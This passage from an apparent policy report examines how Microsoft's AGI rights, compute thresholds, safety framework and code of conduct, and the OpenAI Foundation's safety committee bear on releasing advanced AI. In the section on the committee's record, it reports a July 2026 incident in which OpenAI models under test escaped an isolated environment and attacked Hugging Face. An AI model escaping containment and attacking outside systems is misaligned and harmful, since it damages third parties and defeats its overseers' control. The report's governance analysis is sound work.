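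The April 2026 announcement does not make clear what happened to Microsoft's research rights. If the companies removed the panel and changed nothing else, Microsoft could use the methods behind the AGI until the end of 2030. Or they may have ended Microsoft's research rights altogether, which would do the most to keep those methods from spreading.

### The earlier bar on Microsoft's own AGI work

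The old agreement barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation."

Reporters learned about the bar before Suleyman discussed it. During the restructuring talks, The Information reported that it ran until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. *OpenAI used to prevent Microsoft pursuing AGI* excerpts a Business Insider report that gave the same date and attributed it to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Suleyman's remarks confirm that the restriction existed, but the date comes from anonymous sources, who could be the same person.

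The bar helps explain Microsoft's cautious plans in early 2025. Suleyman described building models three to six months behind OpenAI's, and Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom* quotes him as saying, "Our strategy is to really play a very tight second." Following a leader is also cheaper than competing with it, so Microsoft might have chosen this strategy even without the bar.

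None of these reports gives a safety reason for the bar. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason for it, because Microsoft was much richer and could have used the models and methods it received from OpenAI to overtake OpenAI. The bar may still have benefited safety by keeping one of the few companies able to afford AGI development from attempting it independently.

That benefit depended on OpenAI staying intact. The reports don't establish when the bar began. If it already applied in November 2023, the research lab that Microsoft offered Altman could hardly have continued OpenAI's work without violating the bar, and OpenAI, with few staff left, would have had to decide whether to sue.

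### The compute threshold

The October 2025 agreement ended the ban on Microsoft developing AGI itself but kept a limit on compute. The limit applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI. OpenAI disclosed only that the compute thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems developers were then using to train leading models.

It isn't clear what the threshold measured. Goldman and Kahn reported that the earlier limit was in FLOPS, which can mean either a computer's speed or the total number of calculations in a training run. A cluster of chips that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second will perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in 100 days, and a cluster a tenth as fast can reach the same total in 1,000 days. The phrase "size of systems" in the October announcement suggests a limit on the cluster. Microsoft could have stayed below such a limit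 and trained for longer.

As a safety measure, a compute threshold has real advantages. More computing generally produces a more capable model, and a company can estimate the amount before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But several features of this one suggest that it was mainly commercial:

- It applied only to models built with OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft could have built an equally dangerous model of any size with its own methods.
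- It placed no limit on OpenAI.
- Nothing in the announcement links it to tests of what a model can do.
- It ended when OpenAI declared AGI, without even waiting for the panel. Microsoft could then have used a licensed AGI to build a still larger system.

The threshold may have slowed the spread of OpenAI's most powerful methods, which is a modest safety benefit. It would not have mattered until Microsoft trained a model much larger than the leading models of 2025, but that could happen fairly soon. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, June 2026) predicted that the computing used to train frontier models would grow a thousandfold in three years. Steady growth at that rate would be tenfold a year, so developers would reach a fixed threshold of 100 times the current level in two years.

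OpenAI did not mention the threshold at the time of the April 2026 amendment, so whether it survived is unknown. If it survived and an AGI declaration no longer has any effect under the contract, the threshold might now last until the license expires.

Suleyman wrote that his Microsoft team had built every component of its reasoning models itself and had not distilled them from other companies' models. If so, Microsoft wasn't using OpenAI's intellectual property, and the threshold didn't apply. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because Microsoft's engineers had worked with OpenAI's technology for years. Suleyman also had a sales reason to make it, since business customers want to know where a model's data came from.

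### The superintelligence team and its models

On November 6, 2025, nine days after the new agreement, Microsoft announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, led by Suleyman. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance. Goldman and Kahn reported that the team included researchers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Suleyman expected it to take several years to become fully self-sufficient at the frontier.

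In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that he wanted to build systems that had limited autonomy and tended to specialize in one field, such as medicine. He argued that specialized systems would be easier to control than one designed to beat people at everything. His main example was a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult case challenges, compared with about 20% for doctors.

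He acknowledged that people would have to contain a self-improving system and align it with human interests "in perpetuity", and that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee its safety. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, shared the essay under the same title, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. The person who posted it expected accusations of "safety washing", but thought the essay was an honest attempt to grapple with the future.

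Microsoft's 2026 models only partly follow the essay's plan. In June Suleyman announced seven, covering reasoning, coding, images, speech and transcription, along with a medical model that Microsoft would develop with the Mayo Clinic. The medical project fits his idea of specialized systems, but the flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general-purpose reasoning model. Suleyman called it medium-sized and reported that people preferred it to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons, a respectable result, although Sonnet was not Anthropic's largest model. The page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September, still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as the reasoning model, although Microsoft had updated several of the others.

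Microsoft also let outside developers adjust the weights of its models for the first time. Such adjustments make the models more useful to businesses, but further training can weaken a model's refusals, so the results of safety tests on the original version may not hold for a customer's version.

### The safety rules Microsoft set for itself

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company decides whether one of its most capable models is safe to release:

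1. Staff test the model for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and advanced programming, which tend to appear before dangerous ones. They do this during training, before release and at least every six months.
2. If the results show frontier abilities, they test for specific dangers and try hard to draw out everything the model can do. They then rate each danger low, medium, high or critical.
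3. For a high or critical rating, Microsoft adds safeguards and tests again. If it cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.
4. Senior executives, or people they delegate, make the final decision.

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The 2026 version added harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Suleyman's essay treats loss of control as the most serious danger, but Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for it or for manipulation, and writes that it is still researching how to test for both.

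Microsoft's framework rates a model's autonomy as high if the model can do several days' worth of general human work and recover from complex errors, which any AGI could presumably do. Microsoft must then bring the rating down to medium, where a model manages a few hours' work and needs human help with complex problems. Read strictly, this rule would stop Microsoft from releasing an AGI without first making it much less capable. Microsoft may intend something looser, such as restricting the tasks that customers can give the model. Its executives would decide how to apply the rule, and the company can revise the framework with approval from its chief responsible AI officer, although it must publish important changes within 30 days.

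In September 2026 Microsoft added a draft code of conduct for its models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models. Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must not hide its actions from auditors, and must fail at a task if success would seriously violate the code. Hennis's *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026) notes that Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training. The company planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

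Neither the code nor the framework would clearly cover an AGI licensed from OpenAI. The code excludes other companies' models that Microsoft only uses or hosts, as Hennis notes. The framework covers models within the scope of frontier AI laws, which mostly place duties on the developer. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it with more than a third of the computing used to build it. Microsoft could therefore make light changes to OpenAI's AGI and put it into Copilot, probably without triggering Microsoft's own frontier tests.

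Other Microsoft rules would still apply. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company rewrote its general Responsible AI Standard in 2026 and strengthened its pre-release reviews. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the new standard separates the company's duties when it builds a model from its duties when it deploys one. Microsoft might use that standard to choose "appropriate" guardrails, but its ordinary product rules were not designed mainly for AGI.

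#### Public pledges in late 2025 and 2026

Suleyman also made a broader promise in December 2025, telling Bloomberg in *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". He called this a novel position in the industry, which is doubtful because Microsoft and fifteen other developers had promised in May 2024 not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set themselves.

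He repeated the point around November 30, 2026, telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). The strength of the pledge depends on the test for whether a system is aligned or could escape control, and Microsoft has not published one.

On December 8 Microsoft went further and asked for outside authority over AI companies. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for limits on AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt a dangerous release. Smith warned that the AI sector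 would not save itself, according to *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026).

This was a considerable change of emphasis from a year earlier, when Suleyman had told Goldman and Kahn that AI companies should go "as fast as possible" without causing harm, and had largely agreed with a White House adviser who wanted less regulation. The new proposals would at first burden Microsoft less than its competitors, because the testing would apply only at the "true frontier" and Microsoft's own models were behind it. But Microsoft also asked for rules requiring cloud companies to check who is using powerful AI, and those rules would apply to Microsoft directly.

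If Congress adopted the plan, government testers could answer some of the questions that the guardrails phrase leaves open. A government order to halt an AGI's release would bind both companies, regardless of which one the contract allowed to decide.

### Competitive pressure or an independent check?

Microsoft's freedom to build AGI could make development more reckless by adding a rich competitor. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race. Suleyman rejected this framing, but his essay acknowledged "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. If Microsoft limits its models' autonomy and customers prefer a rival's unrestricted models, its managers will have a strong reason to loosen the limits.

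Microsoft said at the outset that it would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and Suleyman called accelerating regardless of the consequences a "crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). If Microsoft kept to this, it would put less competitive pressure on OpenAI. Because Google, Anthropic, Meta and others are already in the field, adding Microsoft also changes OpenAI's incentives less than a first rival would have.

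AI companies often argue that staying at the frontier lets them shape safety norms (*Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). This argument is weak for Microsoft because every developer can use it to justify going faster, and because Microsoft already had influence over safety rules through its cloud business and its work with governments.

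The better argument for having a second AGI developer is that Microsoft could more easily refuse an unsafe OpenAI model. In early 2023 it had nothing comparable to GPT-4, so delaying the new Bing meant giving up its best chance against Google. With a good model of its own, Microsoft could postpone using an AGI it suspected was unsafe and lose some performance instead of a whole product. Its researchers would also be better able to judge OpenAI's safety evidence because they would have faced the same problems.

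That check has limits. Microsoft can decline to use an AGI, but OpenAI can now sell it through other cloud companies. As a major shareholder in OpenAI, Microsoft would also lose money if its warning reduced OpenAI's sales. OpenAI could dismiss the warning as a competitor's tactic, just as Microsoft could have dismissed OpenAI's advice about Bing.

Both effects were probably small through 2026, because Microsoft's models had not reached the frontier. There is no public case of OpenAI rushing a release because of Microsoft's models, or of Microsoft's new team persuading OpenAI to delay one. The competitive pressure will grow more or less automatically as Microsoft's models improve, but the check will work only if Microsoft chooses to give up revenue for it. Microsoft's freedom to build AGI therefore seems more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it, unless the outside testing that Microsoft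 now supports becomes law.

Smith has questioned whether a company should keep this freedom for long. According to Constantin, Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing for the most advanced AI might belong "in a national lab rather than at a company like Microsoft".

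## Microsoft's stake, its computing contracts and the safety powers kept by the OpenAI Foundation

Microsoft can decline to use an OpenAI model, but the clearest right to stop OpenAI from releasing one belongs to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, insisted on this when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Both attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring, but they agreed not to object if certain conditions were met.

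### What the two states required

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan under pressure from both officials, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and spent months negotiating a new one. The California Department of Justice (2025) published the memorandum that Bonta's office and OpenAI signed, and Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. These terms matter most for a release:

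- Only the Foundation can appoint directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation can also remove them. These powers come with a special class of shares, called Class N.
- On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
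- The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.

The committee's power to override the thresholds is valuable because tests of new models are unreliable. If a model scores just below the level OpenAI considers dangerous, the committee can still decide that the margin is too small.

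The mission-only rule stops directors from weighing profit against safety, but it doesn't specify how much risk the mission allows. For example, a director could sincerely believe that releasing a medical model early would save more lives than it endangered. The rule also stops directors from considering the Foundation's own finances, because the Foundation is a stockholder too. This matters because a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation more than $1 billion.

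The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues". It refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the committee's powers, which OpenAI has not published. Those powers presumably cover a decision to launch a model, but probably not a decision to buy so much computing that the company needs to launch quickly.

OpenAI made these commitments to state officials, not to Microsoft. The only parties to the California memorandum are Bonta's office and OpenAI's nonprofit, so Microsoft can neither enforce its terms nor waive them. California can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, but neither state gained the power to stop a release on its own. California's officials would first have to learn of a problem, largely from regular meetings with OpenAI, and then persuade a judge.

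The committee's authority covers OpenAI and the companies it controls, which don't include Microsoft. If OpenAI gave Microsoft an early copy of a model, as it did with GPT-4, and the committee then halted the release, OpenAI would have to stop. Whether Microsoft also had to stop would depend on its license. The committee could avoid this problem by reviewing models before OpenAI shares them, if its unpublished powers extend that far.

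### How the committee has used its power

The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) named Altman, the chief executive, as one of its four leaders, so he was helping to review his own company's releases. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who now chairs it, testified in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that had criticized the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the reasons and dates remain unknown.

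Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power works in practice. He testified under oath, but he is the person with the most reason to defend the committee. A delay that management accepts without complaint is also an easier test of that power than a long halt to a model that OpenAI badly needed to sell would be.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A power over releases could not have prevented the incident, because it happened during testing. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required".

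The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have demanded safer testing if it had known about the earlier warnings. Nobody has said publicly whether it knew. OpenAI later had the committee oversee the investigation. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by critics of the company. That inquiry may become the first real test of whether a state will enforce the 2025 terms.

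The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors therefore bear much of the blame.

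### What a 27% stake can and cannot do

When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group and the Foundation held 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion and the Foundation's about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

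Microsoft's slightly larger stake doesn't give it more control, because only the Class N shares carry the right to appoint directors. But other stockholders can help remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets stockholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. They can't dismiss more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

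If votes match the stakes at closing, the stockholders other than the Foundation together hold 74%, enough to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep. Without Microsoft they hold only 47%, which is not enough, so Microsoft could block any such removal. Microsoft could also help remove a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

These percentages may be out of date, because OpenAI raised more money in early 2026. The Polish technology site CentrumXP, citing Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026, reported that the stake was still 27%, worth $135 billion. Both figures are the same as at closing, so they may not reflect the fundraising.

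It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft's shares also carry consent rights over particular decisions. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its main assets, or to change the mission. The sale provision would normally cover a merger, so the nonprofit now has the kind of veto that Microsoft held from 2019.

The states also required OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, including the merge-and-assist clause, as the principles it will follow. But the company didn't write that clause into its certificate, so Not For Private Gain concluded that the clause doesn't legally bind the company.

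### What Microsoft gained for its support

Microsoft's earlier approval rights covered the restructuring, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent as well as the two states' agreement not to object. The announcement of the October 2025 agreement began with a statement that Microsoft supported the plan.

Jennings and Bonta used their position to bargain for safety terms and a secure role for the nonprofit. Microsoft received ordinary shares in place of its capped claim on profits, a longer license that covered models made after AGI, and permission to build its own AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

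Microsoft also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Fortune (2025) counted the end of Microsoft's cloud exclusivity as another concession, although Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API until the April 2026 amendment.

### Computing supply as leverage

Microsoft's 2019 contract made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The companies later loosened this to a right of first refusal, which ended in October 2025. Even this weaker right gave Microsoft early notice of OpenAI's plans and a way to delay them.

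A sole supplier of computing could slow a release even without the right to veto it. If Microsoft delivered chips late, OpenAI would finish training later. If it supplied too few chips to run a finished model, OpenAI would have to limit the number of users. Neither problem would necessarily make the model safer. A company short of computing might even cut its safety tests to keep to a launch date, since it needs the same chips for testing and training.

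The $250 billion commitment is more likely to hasten releases. The companies' announcement gave no schedule for the purchases, but if OpenAI spread them evenly over ten years, it would owe $25 billion a year. Its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was a little over $20 billion. At that rate of spending, $6.25 billion would fall due during a three-month safety delay, while the new model earned nothing. OpenAI's managers would therefore feel pressure to release the model sooner, even if nobody at Microsoft mentioned a release date.

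Under the mission-only rule, directors should ignore the computing bill when they decide a safety question. The rule gives much less protection when managers plan the launch and decide how long testing takes, which usually happens well before directors see the results.

The April 2026 amendment created another possible source of delay. Under the terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced, OpenAI's products must appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. If Microsoft could support a product but preferred not to, OpenAI might have to wait. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrased the condition as "unable or unwilling", which would let OpenAI go ahead in either case. That reading is more sensible, and the full contract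 may well be worded that way. The companies also didn't specify in the announcement how long a product must be on Azure before it can appear elsewhere.

Microsoft's leverage has weakened as OpenAI has found other suppliers. By April 2026, OpenAI had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, Foley noted. It also signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. That contract reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft but gave two OpenAI directors a personal interest in how much computing the company buys.

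Microsoft would also lose a lot by cutting OpenAI off. CentrumXP reported that Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 and was owed a further $6 billion. A threat to stop supplying OpenAI would therefore be hard to believe except in an extreme dispute.

The best-documented disagreements over timing, the India test and the Bing launch, were about Microsoft's own products, not OpenAI's supply of computers. Murati's testimony about the 2022 revenue target describes Microsoft's influence on OpenAI's commercial plans, but she connected it to the next investment. Pressure through computing would be hard to detect in any case, because late chips and crowded data centers usually have innocent explanations.

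### Two boards with mostly the same members

At first every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said that the directors largely deferred to Altman.

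Weissman's claim goes too far. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, although it had to take him back within days, and the committee has since delayed releases. But the overlap is a serious weakness, because the Foundation's main power over the company is to replace its directors, and most of the people voting would be deciding whether they or their colleagues keep their seats.

OpenAI replies that the Foundation remains in control because it can replace the company's directors at any time. OpenAI says it chose shared directors to "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success aligned. This argument has some merit, since the directors of 2022 learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and people who sit on the company's board should at least know what it is about to release. The mission-only rule also means that, on safety questions, a shared director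 has no competing legal duty to stockholders. But directors who spend most of their time on sales and fundraising may come to see safety questions from the company's point of view. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a California news organization, asked what would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Testifying at trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's legal powers. The answer was still odd coming from the nonprofit's chair, because a nonprofit committee can overrule the company on safety.

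The overlap changed only slightly in 2026. In July two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He has no vote on the company's board. He and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who aren't also company directors. If all 11 voted and a simple majority decided, they would need votes from four of the others to replace a company director.

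*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, since the states had required a second such director by late October. His seat on the Safety and Security Committee matters more than the number of directors because, unlike most directors, he has the technical knowledge to dispute the company's evidence.

### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI announced its confidential June 2026 IPO filing because it expected a leak, and it had not yet decided when to go public, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. Dina mentioned 2027 as a possible date. No public prospectus had surfaced by early December 2026.

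Selling new shares would reduce both Microsoft's percentage and the Foundation's, but it would not by itself affect the Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give those up. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to any change that would significantly weaken them. That notice would give the state time to go to court, but it does not itself let the attorney general veto the change.

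The committee's approval right comes from a separate contract between the Foundation and the company, so keeping the Class N shares would not be enough to protect it. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers over directors and the committee's rights will remain in place after a stock market listing. A prospectus would normally describe these arrangements and any special rights of large stockholders, and could reveal whether Microsoft's shares carry a veto.
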